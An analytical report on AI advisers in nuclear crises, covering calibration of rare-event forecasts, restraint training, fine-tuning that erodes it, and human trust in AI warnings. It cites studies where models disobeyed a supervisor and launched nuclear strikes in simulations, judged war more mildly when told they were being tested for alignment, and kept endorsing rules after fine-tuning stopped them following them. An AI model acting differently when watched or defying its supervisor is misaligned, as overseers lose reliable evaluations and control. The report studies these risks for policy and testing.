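If an event has probability r in each of n independent cases, the chance that it never happens is (1 − r)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−rn). This chance falls to 5% when rn is about 3, so after n cases without the event, the 95% upper bound on its rate is about 3/n. Thirty such cases support a claim that the rate is below 10%, and 3,000 support a claim that it is below 0.1%.

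Even the 3,000 cases would show only that an estimate of 0.1% is not too low. They would be equally consistent with a rate of one in a million, so an adviser that greatly exaggerated the danger could pass this test. The cases also have to be comparable and independent. The 99 questions that bots and professionals shared in the spring 2026 contest could have shown only that the rate was below 3%, even if all of them had concerned rare events and none of those events had happened.

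The Soviet Union tested its first nuclear weapon in 1949, and no country has used one in war in the 77 years since. If each year counts as a case, the upper bound on the chance of nuclear use in war is about 4% a year. Lowering that bound to 0.1% would take until roughly the year 4950, with no use before then. Counting hours instead gives nearly 9,000 times as many cases, but the hourly bound still adds up to about 4% a year. Most of those hours also passed without a crisis, so they are weak evidence of the risk during one.

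The Brier score is a poor guide at such low probabilities. If the true chance is 0.1% in every case, an adviser that always reports 1% scores only 8% worse on average than one that reports the truth, and one that always reports 0 scores just 0.1% worse. With the logarithmic penalty, always reporting 1% makes the average score 85% worse, and an adviser that reports 0 receives an infinite penalty the first time an attack comes. The logarithmic penalty is the better choice for rare threats, but it can't make up for the missing cases.

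### Testing on more common events

An adviser whose forecasts of nuclear attacks can't be tested can still be tested on troop movements, missile tests and border clashes. The conflict test in *What Drives LLM Self-Reflection?* (2026) has 310 cases from five countries, and violence escalated in 21% of them. That many cases would be enough to estimate the overall rate to within about five percentage points. They could show that an adviser usually gives 50% when the right figure is 20%, but not that it gives 0.1% when the right figure is 1%.

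Missile launches are more common. At the rate Hayes reports for the American satellite warning base, testers could collect 3,000 within a year. An adviser could estimate each missile's type and target before the answer was known, and testers could measure how often it mistook a test launch for an attack. Good results would still not prove that the adviser would recognise an attack the enemy had tried to hide.

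Another approach breaks the forecast into parts. In an invented example, an adviser gives a 10% chance that a crisis leads to fighting, a 10% chance that the fighting threatens a nuclear state's survival, and a 5% chance that the state then uses a nuclear weapon. Multiplying these gives 0.05%. Many past crises can be used to test the first figure, but few cases exist for the second and hardly any for the third. If each figure could be wrong by a factor of two in the same direction, the result could be anywhere from 0.006% to 0.4%. The chain also leaves out a launch in response to a false alarm, which could happen without any fighting beforehand.

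*Scalable Delphi* (2026) shows how far related tasks with known answers can help. It had models estimate how often AI agents would succeed at cybersecurity tasks, given other agents' results. The two leading models' estimates had calibration errors of 1.6 to 4.1 percentage points. Those errors are impressively small for estimates of success rates, but even an error of 1.6 points is 16 times the size of a 0.1% risk.

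Testers could use paired questions like Friedman's to check an adviser's probabilities without waiting for an attack. They could ask for the probability of an attack in one session and the probability of no attack in another, and see whether the two add up to 100%. They could also ask about the next day and the next week, since the probability for the week can't be lower than the probability for the day. A model that fails either test has given at least one wrong probability, but a model that passes both may still be far off, because 1% and 99% add up to 100% even if the true chance is one in a million.

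### Ranges and refusals

An adviser can show that its evidence is thin by reporting a range of probabilities. In the earlier example, the base rate was so uncertain that a single alert in quiet times could imply anything from a 1% to a 50% chance of attack. Under the invented thresholds used earlier, any figure in that range justifies checking another sensor and none justifies a strike, so officials can make both decisions without a better estimate. Whether to raise the alert level or disperse forces depends on where in the range the true probability lies.

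Relying on the middle of a range of base rates can understate the risk of an attack. If an official considers base rates of 1 in 100,000, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 equally plausible before the alert, their average is 3.7 in 10,000. One alert then makes an attack 27% likely, compared with 9% using the middle rate alone, and that is enough to justify dispersing forces. *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack* raises the general problem of how doubts about a probability should affect a decision when the stakes include accidental nuclear war. In this example, they strengthen the case for precautions. However, nobody can check whether the range was wide enough, because an attack or its absence doesn't reveal what the true probability was.

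Finally, the adviser could decline to answer. That may be better than inventing a percentage, but the official will then rely on intuition, which Friedman found to be badly overconfident. Declining also makes an adviser's record look better if testers drop the unanswered cases, which are probably the hard ones. Mandel and Barnes checked for a similar effect in the Canadian forecasts, about 16% of which had no number because they used words such as "might". Counting those as 50% worsened the Brier score from 0.074 to 0.097, which is still very good. For a rare threat, 50% would be far too high, so testers should score a refusal as if the adviser had given the base rate.

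An adviser could also give only the part of the answer it can support. It might report that an alert multiplies the odds of attack by 990 and leave officials to estimate the odds before the alert. That figure depends on the false-alarm rate, which testers can check against thousands of quiet days, and on the detection rate, which they can't check without a real attack.

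## How restraint can be trained into a model and whether it lasts

Developers can't easily verify the probabilities an adviser gives for events that never happen, but they can change how often it recommends force. They can put instructions in its prompt, train it on examples of restraint, penalise forceful advice, or write down principles and train the model to follow them. All of these can make a model look more peaceful, but almost nobody seems to have measured whether it still recognises real attacks afterwards.

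### Instructions and temperature

An instruction is the easiest method because it leaves the model itself unchanged. In Elbaum and Panter's wargame, the notes on de-escalation cut the average escalation score by 57%, but their effect was weaker by the end of the game. On the last of the 14 days, the score was 6.5 with the notes and 11.1 without them, a cut of about 40%. The notes also eliminated nuclear attacks, but these were already rare without them, at about six attacks per ten games.

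Elbaum and Panter also lowered the model's temperature, a setting that controls how much chance enters its choice of words, from 1 to 0.01. This cut the average score by 48% without any instruction about restraint. At temperature T, the odds between two possible next words are the original odds raised to the power 1/T. Halving the temperature from 1 therefore squares the odds, so chances of 20% and 80% become 6% and 94%. A low temperature makes a model's usual choices more frequent. This reduces occasional violent actions in a model that usually picks mild ones, but it would increase launches in a model that usually picks a nuclear launch.

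More deliberation doesn't reliably produce restraint. In Touchent's board game, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched nuclear weapons in 40% of runs when its side was already winning. When Touchent told the model to write out all its analysis in English, the figure rose to 93%.

Elbaum and Panter started every game from a neutral scenario, with no invasion or cyberattack under way, and did not count threats that a nation failed to answer. They acknowledge that some escalation is desirable. Touchent's game comes closer to measuring the downside of restraint, because in one version the model's side was losing and could win only by launching. The table compares English and Japanese versions of the whole prompt, with 30 runs of each.

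| Model | Launches when only a launch could win (English → Japanese) | Launches when already winning (English → Japanese) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% → 90% | 40% → 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% → 100% | 53% → 13% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% → 43% | 0% → 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% → 100% | 100% → 97% |

In Japanese, Sonnet and Gemini launched much less often when a launch was unnecessary, but about as often when it was the only way to win. Opus gave up more than half of the launches that would have won the game. By the game's rules that is a loss, though few people would blame an adviser for declining to destroy a country that had no nuclear weapons.

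An instruction lasts only as long as it stays in the prompt, and even then a model may not follow it. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes simulations by Xu and colleagues in which models disobeyed a supervisor's commands and launched nuclear strikes. Better reasoning did not remove the problem. Testers can at least check an instruction's effect easily by running the same cases with and without it.

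### Training on examples

Fine-tuning changes the numbers inside the model that determine its answers, so the effect doesn't depend on anyone remembering an instruction. Developers collect scenarios with good answers and train the model to imitate those answers. But if every example ends in de-escalation, the model can get a perfect training score by always picking the mildest option and ignoring the evidence. So the examples also have to include crises in which raising the alert level was right.

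In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) tried a more useful kind of example, based on everyday decisions such as loan approvals and hotel bookings. A model made a prediction, received the accuracy of a simple statistical rule in similar cases, and then either acted or passed the decision to a person, which is what "escalate" means in the title. By default, the eight models behaved very differently. Some tended to act once that accuracy passed about 54%, while others still tended to hand over the decision at 91%.

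DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then told two models that a wrong action was four times as bad as asking a human. Under the threshold rule, a model should act only if its accuracy is above 75%. The table shows the share of decisions in which the models chose correctly between acting and asking.

| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No cost stated, little or no reasoning | 62% | 65% |
| Cost stated | 64% | 76% |
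| More reasoning | 62% | 73% |
| Cost stated and more reasoning | 79% | 87% |

After fine-tuning on worked calculations of expected cost, Qwen made the right choice essentially every time. This held for cost ratios from 2 to 50 and for film recommendations, which its fine-tuning had not covered. When it wasn't given the accuracy figure, it made one up, and its score fell to about 84%.

Examples like these don't give an adviser a fixed bias. They teach it to weigh false alarms and missed threats by how bad the official says each would be, which is what supporters of unslanted estimates want. But the method worked because someone supplied the probability, and in a nuclear crisis the main difficulty is estimating that probability.

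### Penalising forceful advice

Developers can also score the answers a model generates and train it to give answers that score higher. Any lean toward restraint then comes from the scoring rule, and a small difference in that rule matters a great deal.

Suppose developers subtract a penalty λ every time the model recommends force, whether or not the threat was real. With C_F and C_M as before, force has an expected loss of (1 − p) × C_F + λ and holding off has an expected loss of p × C_M. The model does best by recommending force only when

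p > (C_F + λ) / (C_F + C_M).

If the two errors are equally bad, with C_F = C_M = 1, the threshold for recommending force is 50% without the penalty. A penalty of 0.5 raises it to 75%, and a penalty of 1 raises it to 100%, so the model would never recommend force however strong the evidence. If developers penalise only mistaken force, by raising C_F, the threshold stays below 100%. It is 75% when C_F is 3 and 99% when C_F is 100. Penalising only mistaken force is safer, but the people scoring the answers must know which threats were real. If they don't, they will probably reward advice that merely sounds cautious.

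Developers can also give extra weight in training to the cases on which the model scores worst. *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) tested this on text-generation tasks and got better results on the hardest prompts than ordinary feedback training did. For a crisis adviser, the worst cases could be mistaken strikes or missed attacks, depending on how much harm developers assign to each. If missed attacks scored worst, the method would make the adviser warn more often.

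Ordinary training on human feedback doesn't ensure restraint, because models that have had it can still differ widely in how much they escalate. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), an early wargame study by Rivera and colleagues, reports average escalation scores of 4.8 for Claude 2.0 and 20.9 for GPT-3.5 in the neutral scenario.

### Written principles

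Some developers, including Anthropic, write a description of the character a model should have and train the model to fit it, hoping it will show that character even in situations nobody foresaw. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, used this method to make four models cautious about money. They wanted the models to be moderately cautious, taking a guaranteed $40 over a coin flip for $100 but a 75% chance of $600 over a guaranteed $5.

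One copy of the model had between 8 and 13 first-person principles in its prompt, including "I am risk-averse, not timid", and a second copy had none. Training then pushed the second copy to answer more like the first in open-ended situations, such as planning a budget or responding to an incident.

After training, the two Gemma models were almost as cautious without the principles in the prompt as with them, while the two Qwen models learned much less of the caution. Statements of character worked better than step-by-step rules on all four models, and adding worked examples usually made results worse. The training hardly changed the models' general knowledge.

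The method also had unwanted side effects. The larger Gemma model became too cautious on all the closely balanced gambles in the test, apparently because it answered without doing the calculation. All four models also came to prefer quick rewards more strongly, which would be a drawback in an adviser that shows restraint largely by waiting.

Dhoot and colleagues compared their principle-trained models with models trained directly on examples, using 1,000 worked answers or 600 pairs of better and worse answers. Without the menu of options, the example-trained models often reverted to the format of their training answers and staked the whole budget on the gamble. In the tests that changed the format, the best principle-trained Qwen models averaged 90% and 95%, while those trained on examples averaged 46% to 57%. With Gemma, training on examples worked at least as well as training on principles.

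A crisis adviser would need different principles, because "risk-averse" is as ambiguous as "conservative". A clearer principle would be to recommend reversible steps on weak evidence and irreversible ones only on very strong evidence, and never to adjust a probability to justify either recommendation. No experiment has yet shown how well a model would learn this principle.

### Retraining by the customer

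Military customers have a reason to retrain commercial models that refuse their questions. In *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (2026), FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, who work for a defence vendor, found that some models refused up to 98% of the realistic but sensitive questions that US Army veterans had written. They argue that military models should never refuse a legitimate question.

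An adviser can answer every question about an enemy's missiles and still be very slow to recommend a strike. Refusing to answer is a poor way to be cautious, because an official who asks whether an attack is coming is no safer without an answer. But retraining a model for one purpose could remove restraint that the developer had trained into it for another.

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) shows how little retraining it might take to undo this kind of training. The researchers had models assign ships to trade routes and trained one of them on a huge collection of documents about a charter of fair rules. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When the researchers repeated the fine-tuning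 but replaced 164 of the examples (2%) with ones that favoured profit over the charter, the model followed the charter only 13% of the time.

The two versions were hard to tell apart in conversation. Both could recall the charter, and they endorsed it about equally often. Asking an AI adviser whether it supports restraint would therefore tell an official very little about what it would recommend. The model with the conflicting examples also followed the charter less often as the drawbacks of doing so grew. In a crisis, an adviser might similarly abandon restraint when its drawbacks seemed greatest.

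The models' training generalized only partly to rules missing from the fine-tuning examples. Baines and colleagues left two of the charter's seven rules out of those examples. The documents raised one model's adherence to the two rules from 19% to 53%, and another's from 26% to 37%. Both models followed the other five rules almost perfectly.

Shipping is very different from nuclear war, and Baines and colleagues say that leading companies may use better methods than theirs, but that there is too little public evidence to tell. Until developers publish more, a government that retrains a restrained model should assume that the restraint may be gone.

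### One added sentence

A model may also show restraint mainly when somebody is testing it. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models from 13 developers to play a national leader deciding whether to start a full-scale war to force another government to change its policy. In each scenario, analysts rated the chance of success, domestic support, civilian victims, military victims and economic cost as low or high. This gave 32 possible scenarios, and each model rated its willingness to order the war from 0 to 100.

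Chupilkin ran every scenario ten times with this prompt and ten times with one extra sentence at the start: "You are tested for alignment with human values". Across the 12,800 judgments, average willingness fell from 20.7 to 7.3 with the extra sentence, a drop of 13.4 points (95% confidence interval 10.7 to 16.2). Willingness fell for all 20 models, by amounts ranging from 5.4 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 26.8 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose average fell almost to zero.

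Because the answers bunched near zero, every factor moved them by fewer points. To see whether the priorities had also changed, Chupilkin rescaled the answers so that each model's had the same spread with and without the sentence. The table gives the average effect of changing each factor from low to high, in standard deviations. Raising either of the factors in the first two rows increased willingness to start the war, and raising any of the others reduced it.

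| Factor | Effect without the sentence | Effect with the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 1.14 | 0.79 |
| Domestic support | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Civilian victims | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Military victims | 0.33 | 0.12 |
| Economic cost | 0.29 | 0.08 |

Civilian victims became the most important factor for 12 of the 20 models, up from three, mostly because the chance of success counted for less. The effect of civilian victims rose only slightly, which could easily be chance, and it fell in eight of the models. Military deaths and economic damage, which are also reasons against a war, counted for less too.

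Leaving the sentence in the prompt permanently would give an official advice that took less account of whether the war could be won and how many soldiers would die, even though the sentence works on every model and costs nothing. In a war of choice like this one, an answer near zero may be right in all 32 scenarios. The study has no scenario in which a country faces an attack, so it can't show whether the sentence would also make a model slow to respond to one.

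Chupilkin tested only one sentence, an unusually blunt one, and described each factor only as low or high. He does not claim that the models were deceiving anyone. Whatever the cause, a laboratory with a pass mark of 10 points would approve the average model with the sentence in the prompt and reject it without the sentence. Chupilkin recommends that auditors compare obvious tests with less obvious ones, and report both how low the answers are and how they change with the facts.

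### A lower answer and a better judgment

In the earlier invented example of military build-ups, two kinds of training could make the adviser with the lower threshold look more restrained.

| Adviser | Attacks caught | Exercises mistaken for attacks | Share of build-ups in which it recommends mobilising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 90% | 20% | 27% |
| After training that raises its threshold | 54% | 2% | 7% |
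| After training that improves its discrimination | 90% | 2% | 11% |

The second adviser misses nearly half of the attacks, while the third misses a tenth and makes no more false alarms. A tester who counted only forceful recommendations would still choose the second, because it makes fewer of them.

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, separated changes in threshold from changes in discrimination using simple physical questions, such as whether to use a humidifier in a room that is very dry or dangerously wet. They shifted the thresholds of four models by training each to imitate a copy of itself whose internal signals they had pushed toward "yes". Discrimination did not change significantly, but accuracy rose by one to five percentage points because all four models had been too reluctant to act. Training on the correct answers improved discrimination and raised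 accuracy by 17 to 24 points.

The shifted threshold carried over to all six unrelated tests, but the better discrimination did not. If crisis advisers behave similarly, a lean toward restraint learned from a few scenarios will spread widely, including to situations where it does harm, and skill at recognising attacks will have to come from training on something close to the real task. This is an inference, because Dong and colleagues pushed their models toward acting rather than toward restraint, but there is no obvious reason why a push toward restraint would carry over differently.

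Training can also make discrimination worse. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) asked six models, before and after the training that turns them into assistants, whether a person or an AI had written various German texts. On average, the training reduced discrimination by 0.34 standard deviations. In the earlier bell-curve example, with the criterion at 2, a loss of that size would cut the share of attacks detected from 50% to 37% without reducing false alarms. The same kind of training helped on another task, judging whether negated statements were true. Most of the trained models also overreacted when Laubrock stated a base rate, so an adviser told that a crisis had made attack more likely might raise its estimate too far.

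### Tests for a restrained adviser

To find out what restraint training has changed, testers should give the model a test with known answers, like the one proposed earlier, before and after the training. The model's estimates of the probability of an attack should stay the same or become more accurate. It should need stronger evidence than before to recommend a strike, but not to recommend checking another sensor. If the original model missed 10% of attacks, testers would need about 700 test cases with a real attack for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 15%.

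Besides short deadlines, the cases should include the late stages of a long crisis, when Elbaum and Panter's notes had less effect, and a range of stakes. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) measured how much expected money models would give up to avoid a gamble. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 gave up about 5% at the lowest stakes and about 15% at $10 million, while two smaller models hardly changed. A test at low stakes would have underestimated the caution of the first two. The retrained shipping model's restraint faded as it became more expensive, so a test at low cost would have made that model look more restrained than it was.

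Testers should word some questions so that "yes" is the restrained answer. When Dong and colleagues asked whether using a tool would be a mistake, they found that the apparent caution of four of the 16 models they tested was mostly a tendency to answer "no". Testers should also shuffle the options, as Jensen and colleagues did, because an answer's position in the list can make models more likely to choose it. And they should run each case with and without telling the model that it is a test.

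Two deadlines, two wordings, three levels of stakes, and announced and unannounced versions make 24 combinations. Running each of 700 real and 700 false threats five times under every combination would produce 168,000 answers, fewer than half as many as Jensen and colleagues collected.

The results should show how strongly the advice responds to the evidence, as well as the average level of force. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) reports two similar figures for each model, its overall lean and its response to rising risk. A restrained adviser should still recommend stronger precautions as the evidence of an attack grows. Testers should also include opponents that know about the restraint, since opponents of GPT-5.2 in Payne's tournament learned to exploit its restraint.

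Testers can check whether the restraint lasts by fine-tuning a copy of the adviser on a small share of contrary examples and rerunning all the tests. They should do the same after every ordinary update, because a pass applies only to the version tested.

Even a government that does all this will struggle to convince a rival that its adviser is restrained. Fujimoto and Benz point out that arms inspectors could tell apart two Soviet missiles that looked identical by measuring their neutrons, and that no comparable measurement exists for AI systems. Even if the rival were allowed to run the tests, a later update could change how the adviser behaves.

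## How people act on a warning from an AI adviser

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, the US military circulated an intelligence report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship, and aircraft were already in the air, when officials looked into the report and found that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the incident for CNN that September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. One of their sources called the intelligence report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war".

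### From a manifest to a boarding party

The CNN article, which nuclear-news reposted, describes how a chatbot's guess came to look like an established fact. US Special Operations Command Pacific had some intelligence about the ship's manifest, and an analyst asked a chatbot about it. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and concluded that the cargo was nuclear. The analyst then used AI again to write up the finding as a standard intelligence report, a format that military officials trust. The reformatting added no evidence, so it should not have changed anyone's estimate, but readers apparently could no longer tell that the claim came from a chatbot.

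Suppose, for example, that one ship in 10,000 carries nuclear components, and that the chatbot recognises all of these but also flags one harmless manifest in 100. A flagged ship then has only a 1% chance of carrying nuclear components. Under the invented thresholds used earlier, that justifies only another check. An official who assumes that a standard report is 90% reliable will start planning an interception. American officials did make the check before anyone boarded the ship, but they left this step, the easiest precaution, until almost last.

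The account relies on anonymous sources, and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions. CNN could not find out what the cargo really was, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) reports that three senior Democratic senators have asked for independent investigations. They also want standards that ensure "no disseminated intelligence product contains AI-generated errors". No standard can guarantee that, but it would be easier to require every report to identify the claims that came from AI, as Shanahan proposed for assessments that inform nuclear options. The Pentagon may lack the staff to enforce such a rule. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that its office for the responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026.

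Training the chatbot to recommend restraint would probably not have prevented the error, because as far as CNN reports, the analyst asked about the cargo, not whether to board the ship. Training it to doubt threats might have prevented this false alarm, but would also have made it more likely to miss a real nuclear cargo.

### Too much trust and too little

People may rely on a machine more than its accuracy warrants (automation bias) or reject its advice despite good evidence that it is reliable (algorithm aversion). Either can cause a false alarm. In 2003, American Patriot missile batteries mistook friendly aircraft for threats in two accidents that killed three people, partly because their crews normally left the system on its automated settings. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner that the ship's combat system had correctly identified as civilian, according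 to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026).

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) studied both tendencies in 9,000 adults from nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then usually received a suggestion, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. Each participant did this ten times, and the researchers randomized whether each suggestion was right.

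People with the least background in AI changed their answers after about 20% of the AI's suggestions, those with a moderate background after 25%, and those with the most after 16%. A little training might therefore make officials trust an adviser more than they should. However, Horowitz and Kahn compared people with different backgrounds rather than training anyone, and the factors they measured explained no more than about 2% of the variation in who changed their answers.

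Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier study. They focused on the easier rounds, in which participants could check the AI's advice against the picture. Across all these rounds, including those in which the advice was right, cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% and the comparison group in 9.0%. When the advice was wrong, cadets followed it about 8% of the time and the comparison group 18%, after adjusting for differences such as practice scores.

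The cadets' result is encouraging, but the task made bad advice easier to resist than it would be in a crisis. Participants committed to an answer before they saw the AI's, whereas the analyst in the ship episode asked the chatbot first. Participants could also see the evidence. In the harder rounds of the larger study, where the picture could hide a feature completely, people changed their answers after AI advice more often, by about 3.5 percentage points. An official who receives a missile alert may have even less to check it against.

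Several of CNN's sources said young analysts are especially likely to trust AI uncritically. The cadets' performance doesn't contradict this, because Kahn and colleagues compared them with civilians of the same age rather than with older officers.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of the easier rounds, which would make excessive distrust far more common than excessive trust. That figure is probably misleading, because the analysis seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. It covers 516 cadet rounds, about as many as all the easier rounds with AI advice (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 4/9 ≈ 524). A cadet who kept a correct answer after the AI agreed with it would then count as having rejected the AI's advice. The experiment therefore shows that cadets were harder to mislead, but provides little evidence of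 how often they ignored good advice.

The cadets changed their answers 8.5% of the time when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested and 4.6% of the time when they described it as "still undergoing testing". The description made little difference to the public. Kahn and colleagues treat the cadets' response as a sign of well-placed trust. Trusting a tested adviser more would be sensible in ordinary life, but in this experiment the description was no guide to accuracy, because even the "extensively tested" adviser was right only half the time. A contractor's assurances might influence officers in the same way.

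Neither experiment could test whether people fail to act because a machine has raised no alarm. This matters for the debate about restraint because an adviser that doubts threats would mislead officials mostly by raising no alarm or giving low estimates.

The AI in both experiments only named the aircraft's side, while a language model can also give reasons for its answer. According to Defense One (2026), researchers at Wharton found that people using language models spend less and less time checking the results, and rely on a model's judgement even when they know it is wrong. Defense One also describes a Princeton study in which a chatbot's tendency to agree with users gave them false confidence. Suppose an official suspects an attack and asks a chatbot, which agrees 95% of the time if the attack is real and 60% of the time if it isn't. Its agreement multiplies the odds of an attack by only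 about 1.6, but the official may feel that a second expert has confirmed the suspicion.

### Crying wolf

Officials who trust an adviser at first may stop acting on its warnings after enough false alarms. Researchers have found this "cry wolf" effect in some settings but not in others.

Tornado warnings provide some of the best data, because about three-quarters of American ones are false. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 and found that they killed more people where a larger share of warnings had been false. A one-standard-deviation increase in that share raised expected deaths by 12% to 29%.

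Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed 4,162 residents of the southeastern United States and found that the actual share of false tornado warnings in a county did not predict whether residents took shelter. It was also unrelated to the share that residents thought was false, and people are unlikely to lose trust over false alarms they haven't noticed. Deaths are a better measure than survey answers, but areas with many false warnings may also have other features that make tornadoes deadlier.

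In *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) examined 495 automatic alerts warning air traffic controllers that two aircraft were getting too close. Nearly half were false. Control centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but the study found no evidence that their controllers ignored real conflicts or responded more slowly. Controllers often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded, because they could see the problem developing on their own screens.

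A minister who receives a missile warning has no such screen, so laboratory studies in which people depend on the machine may be a better guide. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) had participants use a computer's advice to decide each night whether to salt a town's roads. Participants followed the advice less and made worse decisions when the computer gave more false alarms, but a slight reduction in false alarms made no significant difference. In *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007) found that frequent false alarms also made people less willing to rely on a system when it was silent.

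Supporters of restraint could use these results to argue that fewer false alarms will keep officials listening, but a higher criterion also misses more attacks. In the earlier bell-curve example, raising the criterion from 1 to 2 cut the share of attacks detected from 84% to 50%. Even if officials responded to every alert at the higher criterion, they would respond to more attacks at the lower one if they acted on at least 60% of its alerts. None of these studies shows what percentage of those alerts officials in a nuclear warning centre would act on.

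Designers can avoid part of this trade-off by sending weak alerts only to duty officers whose job is to check them, so that ministers see fewer false alarms. The officers may still tire of these alerts, but like the air traffic controllers, they can often look at the data themselves.

### How users change the effect of a lean

Developers who decide how far an adviser understates a threat can't control how officials will react to the estimate. Suppose the evidence supports a 30% chance of attack, but the adviser divides the odds by five and reports 8%. Under the invented thresholds from earlier, officials might do any of the following.

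| How the official treats the reported 8% | Probability the official acts on | Raises the alert level (threshold 4.8%) | Disperses forces (threshold 20%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts it | 8% | Yes | No |
| Averages it with a personal estimate of 30% | 19% | Yes | No |
| Knows about the lean and corrects for it | 30% | Yes | Yes |
| Thinks the adviser overstates the odds by a factor of five | 2% | No | No |
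| Thinks the adviser understates the odds by a factor of 25 | 68% | Yes | Yes |

An official who accepts the estimate in effect adopts the developers' threshold, and will disperse forces only when the true probability reaches 56%. Human control then offers little protection, because an official who has stopped looking for independent reasons to doubt a warning can't overrule it. Petrov had such reasons when he dismissed the Soviet satellite warning.

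The official who thinks the adviser exaggerates threats doubles its lean toward restraint. This could easily happen, because even an adviser that leans toward restraint will raise mostly false alarms if attacks are rare enough. Officials who see one false alarm after another may conclude that the adviser warns too readily and discount it further, much as a cautious official can count the harm of a false alarm twice. The official in the last row has heard that the adviser plays down threats but doesn't know by how much, so he corrects too much and ends up more alarmed than the evidence justifies.

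Two officials may react differently to the same report, and either one's reaction may change after the next false alarm, so developers can't produce a particular level of caution by secretly biasing the adviser. Officials can also misjudge an unbiased adviser, but then they have only their own mistake to correct, and a published record of the adviser's forecasts on more common events can help them do it.

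A lean that affects only the adviser's recommendations does less harm when officials misjudge it. If they think the adviser is too quick to recommend waiting, they can ignore the recommendation and still use the 30% estimate. But if they accept every recommendation without reading the estimate, the developers' threshold again determines whether they act.

### Ways to present a warning

There is good evidence for giving officials a numerical probability. In LeClerc and Joslyn's experiment, participants who received the probability of freezing along with the advice followed the advice more and made better decisions. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, gave national security professionals hypothetical decisions with the chances expressed in either words or numbers. Those given numbers were less willing to support risky actions and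 more interested in gathering further information. Supporters of restraint want much the same result, and the estimates did not have to be slanted to produce it. However, the professionals were answering a survey, not deciding within ten minutes how to respond to an attack.

The evidence on explanations is less favourable. Si, Goyal and colleagues asked people to judge factual claims using either a language model's explanations or search results in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2024). The explanations saved time and led to similar accuracy overall, but people relied too much on explanations that were wrong. A 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that the best designs for reducing automation bias get people to question the machine's output and verify it independently. An adviser should therefore link each claim to the original evidence,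 which in the ship episode would have been the manifest.

Si and colleagues also had the model argue both that a claim was true and that it was false. This reduced over-reliance, but people still did no better than with search results. Seeing both arguments also made them less accurate when the one-sided explanation would have been right. Showing the strongest innocent explanation, as Sankaran's false-alarm adviser would, therefore makes most sense where a machine is often wrong. This applies to a single missile alert in quiet times, since ten in eleven of those alerts were false in the earlier example.

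Fewer studies have tested whether officials benefit from knowing what would change an estimate. In *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision-Making*, Friedman and Zeckhauser (2018) distinguished how much new information is likely to change an estimate from the reliability of the evidence and the range of reasonable opinion. Each influenced how national security professionals evaluated a decision. The experiment shows that officials use such information, but it does not show that the information improves their decisions. It would at least help them decide whether to wait. For example, after one alert in quiet times, the adviser could report a 9% chance of attack and add that a second sensor, due to report in a few minutes, will move the estimate to either 99% or 0.1%.

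The order in which people see information also affects how much they rely on an AI. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested designs that made people stop and think, for example by requiring them to answer before they saw the AI's suggestion. These designs reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did, but people liked them least. Busy commanders may dislike them even more. Analysts could still record their own quick estimate before opening the adviser's, which would take seconds and preserve a second opinion.

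A better report on the Chinese ship might have put the chance of nuclear cargo at 1%, as in the invented example, and identified the source as a chatbot's reading of the manifest. It would have attached the manifest, noted that the chatbot might have misread an ordinary item, and recommended that a specialist check the cargo description before anyone planned a boarding.
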